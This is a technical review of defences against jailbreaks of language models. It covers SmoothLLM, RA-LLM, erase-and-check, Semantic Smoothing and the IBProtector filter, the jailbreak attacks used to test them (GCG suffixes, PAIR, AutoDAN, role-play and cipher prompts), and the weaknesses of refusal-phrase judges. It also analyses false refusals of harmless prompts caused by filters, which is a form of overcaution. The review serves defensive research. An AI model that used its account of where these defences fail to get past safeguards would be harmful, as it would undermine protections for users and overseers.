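In 2018, Feng and colleagues used this procedure, which they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word and stopped just before the model's prediction changed. In one example, a paragraph explains that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The procedure cut the question to the word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

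This was typical of the three tasks they tried: reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images. When they searched for the shortest possible result, the average input shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People shown the reduced versions could no longer do the tasks well. On reading comprehension, their score fell from 81 to 32, although they still had the whole paragraph.

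The loss can happen at the first deletion. In one example, a paragraph describes where two American football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" ranked lowest in importance by gradient, so it was deleted first. The question then no longer identified a team, but the model's answer and confidence barely changed. The scores of the remaining words were also unstable. In another example, "advertisement" went from most to least important after one other word was removed.

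Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the models to give low-confidence predictions on nonsense. Fine-tuning them to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs helped somewhat. In reading comprehension, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. In the other two tasks, the average reduced input grew by less than a word.

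These were small, specialised models, but large language models have a similar weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that they may ignore the supplied text and answer from what they already know. They may also refuse because the altered text looks unnatural. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a prompt filter kept the important words.

### Damage from the gap itself

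Removing a word also leaves an input unlike the text the model was trained on. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Explaining one of its predictions involves replacing the word with a mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for a token it never saw in training. That output depends more on the model's random starting values than on anything it learned.

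They measured the damage by removing the same random words in five ways from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned to classify text. Any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of removal. Setting a word's embedding to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than replacing the word with the mask token. Cutting words out of the text, as leave-one-out does, reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from the attention mechanism. They didn't test full stops, which IBProtector uses as filler.

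Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a randomly masked copy of every training example with the same label. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, but lowered accuracy on normal inputs by 0.7 points. It also changed the attribution results. On one dataset, removing the words found by random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but a retrained model's by only 32. The two models may use words differently, but the gap suggests that much of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary model came from its lack of training on inputs with missing words.

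*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this remedy in its definition of a faithful attribution, so scores based on masking count as faithful only if the model saw masked text in training. A defender using a chatbot through an API can't meet that condition, and retraining the target model would give up a main advantage of an input filter, which is that it works without changing the model.

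Replacing a token with a plausible alternative, as the method ReAgent does, produces more natural text. But Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found in *ICE*, using seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, that the choice of replacement also affects how well a score appears to work. They kept the 20% of tokens that a score rated highest and checked how often these preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. A useless score would do so about half the time.

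With the other tokens deleted, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and score did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. For attention scores in a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% when words from other examples filled the gaps. A Qwen model's win rate was about 77% either way. Win rates did not detectably correlate with how well the selected tokens matched words people had highlighted. None of the tasks involved refusing a request, but a filter's designer should expect similarly inconsistent results and test more than one filler.

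*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes another problem with comparing scores. If a score also sets the probability of keeping each token, a method with higher average scores keeps more text and may look better for that reason alone. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows a prompt's influence through the model's own intermediate text, and improved faithfulness by 11% to 16% on average over scores that ignore those steps. The gains were consistent, but they were measured by altering inputs, so damage to those inputs could have affected the results too.

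### Signalling

Signalling can be extreme when developers train a selector together with a predictor. Jethani and colleagues found that one such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues also prove that one selected feature can be enough to encode the label whenever each input has one correct label and there are at least as many features as labels. A prompt of two tokens would therefore be long enough to encode a choice between refusing and answering.

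A jointly trained selector can also omit a word that determines how to interpret the others, such as "translate" in a prompt. It could use the word to decide what else to keep, then leave it out. In synthetic tests where one variable determined which of the others mattered, three jointly trained methods selected that variable only 24% to 62% of the time.

Training a fresh predictor on the masked inputs doesn't expose signalling, because the new predictor can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead evaluate the selections with EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random masks, which keep each feature half the time and contain no code. Under this test, L2X's accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. Their replacement, REAL-X, trains the selector with a predictor that has also learned from random masks. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X,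 and it selected the controlling variable every time in the synthetic tests. REAL-X therefore works well in these tests, although its predictor must learn from masked inputs.

IBProtector's target model is frozen, so it can't learn a new code, but an extractor could exploit how the model already responds to broken text. Liu and colleagues report that when the filter replaces too many tokens, the target model may reply "I'm sorry, but it's unclear...". Safety refusals often begin with "I'm sorry" too, so an extractor that detected an attack could get a low loss on those first words by making the prompt unintelligible, without preserving the harmful request.

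The compactness loss does little to prevent this, since at the default setting it doesn't penalise replacing half of an attack's tokens at random. The divergence term penalises genuine refusals too. If the extractor learned this strategy, it would be making the safety decision itself, and a harmless prompt that it mistook for an attack would reach the model with some of its tokens replaced.

A developer could adapt EVAL-X to check for this. They would train a separate classifier to recognise harmful requests in randomly masked prompts, then run it on the filter's output. If the target model refused a filtered attack in which the classifier found no harmful request, the model probably refused because the filter had damaged the prompt. The classifier would have to learn from random masks, because one trained on the filter's own masks could learn to infer whether a prompt was harmful from which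 tokens the filter had deleted.

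## Random deletion as a comparison: guarantees and results

A filter that damages prompts at random does not need to score tokens. If random damage stops an attack, a bottleneck filter that stops the same attack may work because it damages the prompt, rather than because of which tokens it chooses. Several random filters also have mathematical guarantees, which depend on assumptions about the attack.

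### SmoothLLM and the k-unstable suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops the attack. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt and replaces a share $q$ of the characters in each, chosen at random. The target model responds to every copy, and a judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random response from those with the majority label, counting a tie as safe.

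The guarantee assumes that the suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change. Suppose the suffix has 20 characters, each changes independently with a probability of 10%, and $k$ is 2. The probability that one copy breaks the suffix is

$$\alpha = 1 - 0.9^{20} - 20(0.1)(0.9^{19}) \approx 0.608$$

With 11 copies, the defence succeeds if at least six of them break it:

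$$\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{11-t} \approx 0.771$$

With 101 copies, the vote succeeds about 99% of the time. But voting helps only when a single copy breaks the suffix more than half the time. If $k$ is 3, a single copy breaks the suffix with probability 0.323, and the vote over 11 copies succeeds 11% of the time.

The full certificate replaces independent changes with a fixed number, $M$, spread at random over a prompt of $m$ characters. If the suffix has $m_S$ characters, the probability that exactly $i$ of the changes land in it is

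$$\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

Robey and colleagues print $\binom{M}{i}$ in place of the first coefficient, presumably by mistake, since the probabilities then don't sum to 1. Their proof also assumes that changing characters in the request itself doesn't affect the outcome.

In the original experiments, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 without a defence. With random replacement and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 roughly halved. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

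Robey and colleagues also tried returning the response to the unedited prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak. They report that this restored normal performance on an instruction-following test. The description probably contains an error, because if the edited copies of an attack failed to jailbreak the model, the rule as written would return the response to the unedited attack.

### Testing the assumption

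Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success rate on Llama 2 changes as more of the suffix's characters change. It declines gradually, whereas the assumption predicts a sudden drop to zero. For random replacement, their fitted curve is

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

This falls below 5% at six changes. When the changes form one continuous block, their curve for that case takes about 28.

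They replace the assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. In the example above, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed success of the 11-copy vote from 77% to about 70%. However, they estimate $\varepsilon$ from an average over many prompts. If one suffix in twenty still works after almost any change, its copies will fail together, and adding more copies won't help.

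The original SmoothLLM results also fit the assumption poorly. Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters can bring GCG's success rate below 1%. But when they ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with two copies and the same rate of change, 14% to 40% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of edit. An attack succeeded only if both copies failed, so single copies must have failed at least that often.

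Fluent attacks are a harder case. A role-play prompt is still recognisable after a tenth of its characters are changed, so $k$ may exceed the number of changes, in which case the formula gives no guarantee. The prompt also has no separate suffix to damage, and edits heavy enough to make the scene unreadable would make the request unreadable too. SmoothLLM may still stop some of these prompts, but experiments are needed to measure how many.

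Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, avoid assumptions about suffixes by starting from $\alpha$, the probability that the model refuses one randomly edited copy. They prove that the vote succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

The bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.87 for 95% success with 11 copies. It is described as tight, but by the exact binomial sum 0.73 is enough. The value of $\alpha$ also has to be measured for each attack, so the result gives no guarantee against untested attacks.

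### RA-LLM

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, delete tokens instead of changing characters. Their defence, RA-LLM, first checks whether the model refuses the full prompt. If it doesn't, RA-LLM makes 20 copies, each missing a random 30% of the tokens, and looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" at the start of each response. It rejects the prompt if more than 20% of the copies (at least five) lead to a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the response to the full prompt, so the deletions don't affect the answer.

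The low threshold makes RA-LLM much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose the model refuses each copy of an attack with a probability of 0.323, as in the example with $k=3$. The five-in-20 rule then stops the attack 82% of the time, compared with 11% for the majority vote. The rule also rejects some harmless prompts that become confusing when words are deleted, such as "Do you like apples?" without "like". If the model has a 10% chance of refusing each copy of a harmless prompt, RA-LLM rejects the prompt 4% of the time. This rises to 37% if the chance of refusing each copy is 20%.

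Cao and colleagues prove a theorem about when RA-LLM must reject an attack. It counts only copies of the prompt that have lost every adversarial token, and these alone must exceed the 20% threshold. A copy that loses 30% of its tokens has a 30% chance of losing any particular token, but at most a 9% chance of losing two particular tokens, so at the default settings the theorem can cover at most one adversarial token.

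The experimental results are far better than the theorem suggests. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 98.7% to 10.7%, and the benign answering rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7%. On another model, Guanaco, the benign answering rate fell from 95.3% to 92.0%. RA-LLM also worked on popular handwritten jailbreak prompts, which are fluent. Their success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 82% to 8%, with no change in the benign answering rate.

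Some of these refusals may again come from confusion over missing words. Robey and colleagues found that the model was also confused when SmoothLLM changed many characters. It often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which some judges count as a successful jailbreak rather than a refusal.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain a stronger guarantee by trying every deletion of a given kind. Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety classifier on the prompt and on versions with up to $d$ tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the classifier labels any version harmful. Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the classifier labels the bare request $P$ harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $EC$ be the same for the whole procedure. For every added sequence $a$ of at most $d$ tokens,

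$$\mathbb{E}_P[EC(P+a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[h(P)]$$

The guarantee holds because one of the erased versions is the original request, so the procedure detects the attack at least as often as the classifier detects the request alone. The added tokens can be gibberish or fluent prose, but the prompt must contain the request word for word. If PAIR rewords the request, no deletion recovers the original and the guarantee doesn't apply.

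The number of versions depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The last column assumes a 36-token prompt with at most 20 tokens erased.

| Added tokens covered | Growth with prompt length $n$ and limit $d$ | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | $d$ | 21 |
| One block anywhere | $nd$ | 531 |
| Tokens scattered anywhere | $n^d$ | About 55 billion |

The certified detection rate equals the classifier's detection rate on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, detected 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, detected all 120 in its test set.

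The guarantee is possible because a single harmful label is enough to reject a prompt. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the erased versions, with a limit of 20 erased tokens, could not guarantee protection against a suffix longer than 10 tokens. But the single-label rule also produces more false alarms as the number of versions grows. If the classifier wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently, the procedure would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 41% with 531. In their suffix tests, it accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts, but these were simple questions averaging about 14 tokens, such as one about the life of Marie Curie.

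### Rewriting instead of deleting

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same voting scheme as SmoothLLM but replaces the random edits with rewrites intended to keep the prompt's meaning. A language model corrects the spelling, changes the verb tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. In the full version, a small trained network selects the rewrites for each prompt. It tends to select summaries for attacks and spelling corrections for harmless requests.

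Ji and colleagues compared the defences on 50 harmful requests per attack, using attacks made for the undefended model. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts. To measure harm to ordinary use, they recorded how often responses met an instruction's stated requirements and how often GPT-4 preferred them to an older model's responses. The figures for Vicuna, in percent, include two of SmoothLLM's edit types.

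| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered changes | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| SmoothLLM, one block changed | 8 | 54 | 54 | 29.2 | 70.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| Summaries only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Semantic Smoothing, trained choice | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

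Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks but halved the share of requirements met, a much larger loss than Kumar and colleagues found with their simple questions. Semantic Smoothing stopped nearly as many GCG attacks with little loss in ordinary use, but its network had been trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts and on harmless instructions from the same collection as those in the test.

The rewrites also showed that a model can interpret GCG suffixes as instructions. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the suffix in 17 cases and turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request for computer code or a cheerful tone, in the other 83. People who saw a response and two paraphrases picked the paraphrase that matched the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A suffix can therefore carry information about the style of a harmful answer, even if it has no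 bearing on whether the model should refuse.

### Tests on newer models

Pratap and colleagues also tried these defences on the 100 fluent jailbreak prompts that got past the perplexity filter. The mean attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 16.0% with Semantic Smoothing. Four of the six models had refused every prompt without a defence, so nearly all the room for improvement was in Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

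On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that altering characters disrupts the surface text that the model learned to refuse but leaves the story intact. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, one or two would reach that level by chance.

One method hides 30% of the tokens at random and asks the model to fill them in. It gave the lowest mean, 10.7%. It halved the success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%, but raised it on Phi-4, from 24% to 36%. The most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

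The result for erase-and-check is harder to interpret. The original procedure only blocks prompts, so it can't make an attack more successful, yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful attacks among prompts whose erased versions were all unsafe. If "unsafe" was the safety classifier's label, the original rule would have blocked all 91. The implementation Pratap and colleagues tested probably differs from the one Kumar and colleagues certified.

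These results don't contradict the proofs, because the prompts fall outside the proofs' assumptions. They show that a defence's success against attacks on 2023 models is weak evidence that it will work against fluent prompts and on newer models. Pratap and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts, so their figures can't show which defence best balances blocking attacks with answering harmless prompts.

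### What a bottleneck filter has to beat

To justify choosing tokens by their information, a bottleneck filter needs a lower attack success rate than random deletion at equal damage to harmless prompts. The Vicuna results allow a rough comparison between summaries and SmoothLLM's random block changes. Both left almost the same share of requirements met, 29.1% and 29.2%, but PAIR succeeded 28% of the time against summaries and 54% against block changes. If damage is measured by requirements met, summarising is clearly better. But summaries scored lower on GPT-4's preferences, 63.1% against 70.1%, so they did more damage by that measure.

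Selecting tokens carefully doesn't always work better than deleting them at random. Kumar and colleagues built three faster variants of erase-and-check and tested them on GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions of each prompt detected over 90% of the attacks. Repeatedly deleting whichever token most raised the classifier's harmfulness score detected over 94%, but using gradients to learn which tokens to delete detected only 76%. The random method had the advantage of erasing only from the end of the prompt, where the suffix was.

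A fair test would also match the number of copies, since IBProtector sends one edited prompt to the target model and SmoothLLM sends several. The most direct control is to shuffle each mask that IBProtector produces, so that the same number of full stops replaces random tokens. The experimenter can then adjust the number of replacements until the shuffled masks reduce the quality of harmless answers as much as the originals do. If the shuffled masks still stop as many attacks, the extractor's choice of tokens gives no advantage over random choice.

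## Tests of IBProtector on recorded attacks

Liu and colleagues compared IBProtector with six other defences, including two that edit prompts at random, and tried several filler tokens. For these comparisons, they used PAIR or GCG to generate each attack prompt against the undefended model, then sent the same recorded prompt through every defence. They didn't test IBProtector against shuffled versions of its own masks.

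### Set-up and main results

The tests ran both attacks on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, once against Vicuna-13B and once against LLaMA-2-7B. For each attack and model, the first 120 prompts were used for testing and the other 400 for training. The table gives attack success rates and, under "Answered", the benign answering rate on 230 TriviaQA questions, all in percent. Fine-tuning and unlearning retrain the target model, while Self Defense prompts a language model to judge whether the finished response is harmful.

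| Defence | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, Answered | LLaMA-2, PAIR | LLaMA-2, GCG | LLaMA-2, Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 97.8 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.5 | 32.5 | 94.8 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 97.0 |
| Unlearning | 66.7 | 40.8 | 92.2 | 49.2 | 12.5 | 97.4 |
| Self Defense | 44.2 | 12.5 | 79.6 | 45.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 |
| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 43.3 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
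| RA-LLM | 34.2 | 8.3 | 95.2 | 40.0 | 4.2 | 97.0 |
| Semantic Smoothing, summaries | 20.0 | 1.7 | 95.7 | 40.8 | 10.0 | 96.5 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 97.0 |

With IBProtector, Vicuna gave three fewer answers out of 230 and LLaMA-2 gave four fewer. On Vicuna, 23 PAIR attacks succeeded against IBProtector and 24 against Semantic Smoothing, and the two defences tied on GCG. With only 120 prompts, 23 successes are consistent with a true rate of about 13% to 27%. IBProtector's lead is much clearer on LLaMA-2, where 20 PAIR attacks succeeded, compared with 48 for RA-LLM, the next-best defence.

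Some of the test conditions favoured IBProtector. Liu and colleagues gave SmoothLLM a single copy, to match IBProtector's one edited prompt, so it could not vote across copies. They also trained IBProtector on the same two attacks they tested it on, while the three smoothing defences had no such training. AdvBench contains near-duplicate requests, so some of the 120 test requests may closely resemble training requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoided the near-duplicates by using a subset of 50 requests.

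For the harmless questions, Liu and colleagues removed the models' default system prompts because the prompts caused extra refusals. A service that keeps its system prompt might answer fewer harmless questions than the table shows.

### Unseen attacks, other models and ciphers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the filter had learned only the two attacks in its training data by trying it on recorded prompts from three others: AutoDAN; GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates; and ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and nests them inside other tasks. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 88.6% to 18.9% on 185 prompts for Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on 138 prompts for LLaMA-2. With Semantic Smoothing, the rates were 49.2% and 5.1%. SmoothLLM, again with one copy, reduced the rate only to 81.1% on Vicuna and raised it to 35.5% on LLaMA-2. These results are better evidence than the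 main table because no defence had trained on these attacks.

The extractor trained on Vicuna-13B was also tested in front of six other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it still reduced the success of PAIR prompts. SmoothLLM did little even with more copies, which partly answers the objection about testing it with a single copy. The closed models resisted most of these prompts without a defence, so the test gives less evidence about IBProtector's effect on them.

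Another test used 50 requests in cipher against GPT-4. IBProtector reduced the attack success rate from 56% to 24% with a Caesar cipher and from 30% to 18% with Morse code. But Liu and colleagues filtered each request before encoding it. A real attacker would send text already in cipher, so the filter would have to select which fragments of the cipher text to keep.

The cipher test also had no harmless prompts for comparison. A garbled request is harder to decode, so GPT-4 might have failed on filtered harmless requests just as often. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows how such a test can mislead. Its automatic judge marked 91% to 99% of encoded harmful prompts as refused, but it also wrongly counted a reply as a refusal when the reply merely repeated the cipher text.

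### Ablations, false alarms and running cost

Liu and colleagues tested variants of IBProtector on Vicuna against PAIR attacks. Lowering the target keep-rate $r$ replaced more tokens, which reduced attack success but also reduced how often Vicuna answered harmless prompts, so they kept $r$ at 0.5. Training the whole extractor worked less well than training only its last layers, which they attribute to the training data being small and low in quality.

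A larger extractor made little difference. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 replaced TinyLlama as the extractor, two fewer of the 120 PAIR attacks and two more of the 120 GCG attacks succeeded against LLaMA-2.

When each masking decision depended on the previous five, attack success on Vicuna rose from 19.2% to 24.2% for PAIR and from 1.7% to 9.2% for GCG. Liu and colleagues report that with this version, Vicuna answered 99.2% of harmless questions and LLaMA-2 answered 97.5%. Neither percentage is possible with 230 questions, but they match 119 and 117 out of 120, so the apparent gain in harmless answers may come from using a different set of questions.

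The test for false alarms used 100 harmless questions containing "bad" words, written by GPT-4o. Most filters had no significant effect on the answering rate. The published examples contain mild swearing, as in a complaint about procrastination. These are easy cases because a model is unlikely to mistake swearing for a dangerous request. Questions about killing a Python process or the lethal dose of a medicine would be a harder test.

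The filter adds little running time. The average per prompt rose from 4.59 to 4.89 seconds, an increase of 6.5%. SmoothLLM took 4.73 seconds per copy and Semantic Smoothing 9.28.

### What the choice of filler reveals

Liu and colleagues tried replacing deleted tokens with an exclamation mark, the unknown-word token, a space or a random token instead of the usual full stop. The results are again in percent.

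| Filler | Vicuna, PAIR success | Vicuna, Answered | LLaMA-2, PAIR success | LLaMA-2, Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 97.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7 | 96.1 | 10.8 | 95.7 |
| Unknown-word marker | 12.5 | 92.6 | 8.3 | 92.2 |
| Space | 5.8 | 92.6 | 28.3 | 97.8 |
| Random token | 2.5 | 89.6 | 1.7 | 67.4 |

When random tokens replaced the deleted ones, three of 120 PAIR attacks succeeded on Vicuna, compared with 23 when full stops replaced them. If the same extractor chose which tokens to delete in both cases, better choices can't explain the improvement. Random fillers damage the prompt more. With them, LLaMA-2 left a third of the trivia questions unanswered.

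On each model in the table, fillers that let fewer attacks succeed also left fewer harmless questions answered, apart from one tie on Vicuna. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence of good token selection unless the rate of harmless answers also stays high. The extractor's choices still have some value, because with full stops as the filler, the filter stopped most attacks while barely reducing the number of harmless questions answered.

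The choice of filler affects how many harmless questions the model answers, since the difference between 67.4% and 97.0% is far too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filler has no significant effect on the defence ($p = 0.54$), but their test combines each filler's ranks across all measures, so random tokens' better ranks for blocking attacks offset their worse ranks on harmless questions.

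### Judging success by refusal phrases

All these success rates depend on a list of 34 phrases. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains none of the phrases and is an attempt at harmful content. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "As an". A bomb tutorial that mentions that a step is illegal would count as a refusal, as would any answer containing "As an example". A reply that apologises for not understanding a broken prompt counts as a successful defence.

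The benign answering rate uses the same list, so it counts a confused reply as a failure only if the model apologises. The high rates therefore show that the model seldom apologises when given filtered trivia questions, but not that its answers are right. In the one harmless example that Liu and colleagues print, the model correctly identifies hush puppies from a recipe with about a dozen gaps.

In the paper's printed examples, IBProtector broke up a role-play about hacking a government database and a GCG prompt about manipulating share prices. Vicuna had answered both prompts before filtering. Afterwards it recognised the danger, as the method is meant to help it do, and refused both, naming the crime or the unethical conduct as its reason.

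The examples on LLaMA-2 are less convincing. In one, labelled a PAIR attack, a content creator asks how to make work visible to a large audience. Without the filter, the model gives ordinary advice about platforms and search engines, and the printed part of its reply contains no refusal phrase. With the filter, it calls the question unclear and potentially harmful and declines to help. The phrase rule counts this as a stopped attack, although it is a false refusal caused by the filter. The other example is a GCG prompt about stealing credit-card details, which LLaMA-2 refused even without the filter.

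Besides checking for phrases, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 (declining) to 5 (full compliance). With the filter, the average rating for PAIR fell from 3.008 to 1.483 on Vicuna and from 1.617 to 1.125 on LLaMA-2. For GCG on Vicuna, it fell from 4.300 to 1.042, which strongly supports the phrase-based result.

Without the filter, the 120 responses to PAIR attacks on LLaMA-2 averaged 1.617 in GPT-4's scoring, which is a total of 74 points above the minimum. A fully compliant response scores four points above the minimum, so at most 18 responses (15%) can have complied fully, yet the phrase rule counted 81 successful attacks. With the filter, at most three responses can have complied fully. By GPT-4's scores, the filter still helped, but most of the attacks it stopped had apparently produced little harm.

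Phrase matching can also count responses with objectionable content as refusals. GPT-4's scores for undefended LLaMA-2 under GCG averaged 2.517, which puts them 182 points above the minimum in total across all responses. The 33 responses that phrase matching counted as successes can account for at most 132 of those points, so GPT-4 must have scored some of the supposed refusals above the minimum.

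The third measure, the harm score, comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, not to detect harm. Liu and colleagues found that the score depended closely on response length, so they scored only the first 500 characters. The filter lowered the score for both attacks on both models, but a confused reply could also lower it.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of the judge by running the same two attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and scoring the responses in two ways. One method checked for refusal phrases, and the other used a language model to apply StrongREJECT, a rubric for how specific and convincing a response is.

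| Attack and target | Success by phrases | Success by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Llama 2-7B | 88% | 8% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 96% | 34% |
| GCG, Llama 2-7B | 34% | 18% |
| GCG, Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% |

The gap is widest for PAIR on Llama 2, where IBProtector also had its clearest lead. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the rubric judge against separate human labels, so its figures aren't exact either. But the kind of error is easy to recognise in a test with requests translated into rarely used languages, where 31 of Vicuna's 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

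They also sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without a jailbreak, at a common sampling setting. For half the requests, at least one reply counted as a success under the rubric. Liu and colleagues always used the model's most probable response, so their figures don't cover users who repeat a request.

### Better judges

Phrase lists remain in use because they are free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one as its main judge for about 215,000 responses, with a language model as a second judge.

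In *JailMeter*, a language model splits the response into short passages and picks out those that answer the original malicious question. Two further steps score the selection for relevance, $s_{\text{rel}}$, and conciseness, $s_{\text{con}}$, and the program revises it until the following quality score stops improving:

$$\text{quality} = s_{\text{rel}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{con}})$$

A final step decides whether the selected passages completely answer the question. Like the bottleneck objective, the formula rewards relevance and penalizes excess, but its scores are a language model's ratings, not measured information.

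*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports a test of the judge on 330 labelled responses from GPT-4o mini, excluding any that contained a refusal phrase. Only 73 were successful jailbreaks, so a phrase list, which would count all 330 as successes, would be right 22% of the time. *JailMeter* reports 97.3% accuracy for the full method and 87.9% for the final step alone, so removing irrelevant text helped the judge.

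The researchers also found that some attacks succeed much less often than their inventors reported. Attacks that repeatedly reword a request can lose its harmful purpose, so the model helps with something else. This would explain how a PAIR prompt became a question about promoting creative work.

Mu compared six judges on two sets of human labels, using the same language model for every judge that needs a general-purpose one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, scored highest on both sets, reaching 95.2% on JailMeter's own. StrongREJECT scored 93.0% on that set, although *JailMeter* had reported 80.9% for it using a different language model. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on its language model as well as its method.

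Judging replies with a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a yes-or-no judge marked 61% to 70% of plain harmless prompts as successful attacks, though they contained no attack. The judge was detecting whether the model had replied without refusing, which is roughly what a phrase list does. Pratap and colleagues guarded against such errors by having three people check a sample of their automatic judge's labels.

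### Recognising harm or refusing more often

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish between defences that detect harmful prompts and those that only make a model refuse more of everything. They measured the average change in refusal probability for harmful and harmless prompts, and whether the gap between the two groups widened. They worked mainly with models that read both images and text. Safety reminders and retraining tended to raise refusals in both groups, while rewriting the query widened the gap. Random noise had little effect on either.

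IBProtector does well by this standard. On Vicuna, it raised refusals of PAIR prompts by 68.3 percentage points and refusals of trivia questions by 1.3. But the attacks are long role-plays or contain strings of gibberish, while the harmless prompts are quiz questions, so the two groups differ in form as well as harmfulness. A filter that broke every role-play, harmful or not, and left every quiz question intact would produce the same numbers. The imbalance in IBProtector's training data could have taught the extractor to do that.

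Testing the filter on harmless role-plays and on harmless questions with GCG suffixes would help distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues ran neither test, but the content creator's question is in effect a harmless role-play, and the filtered model declined to answer it.

### An outside test on newer models

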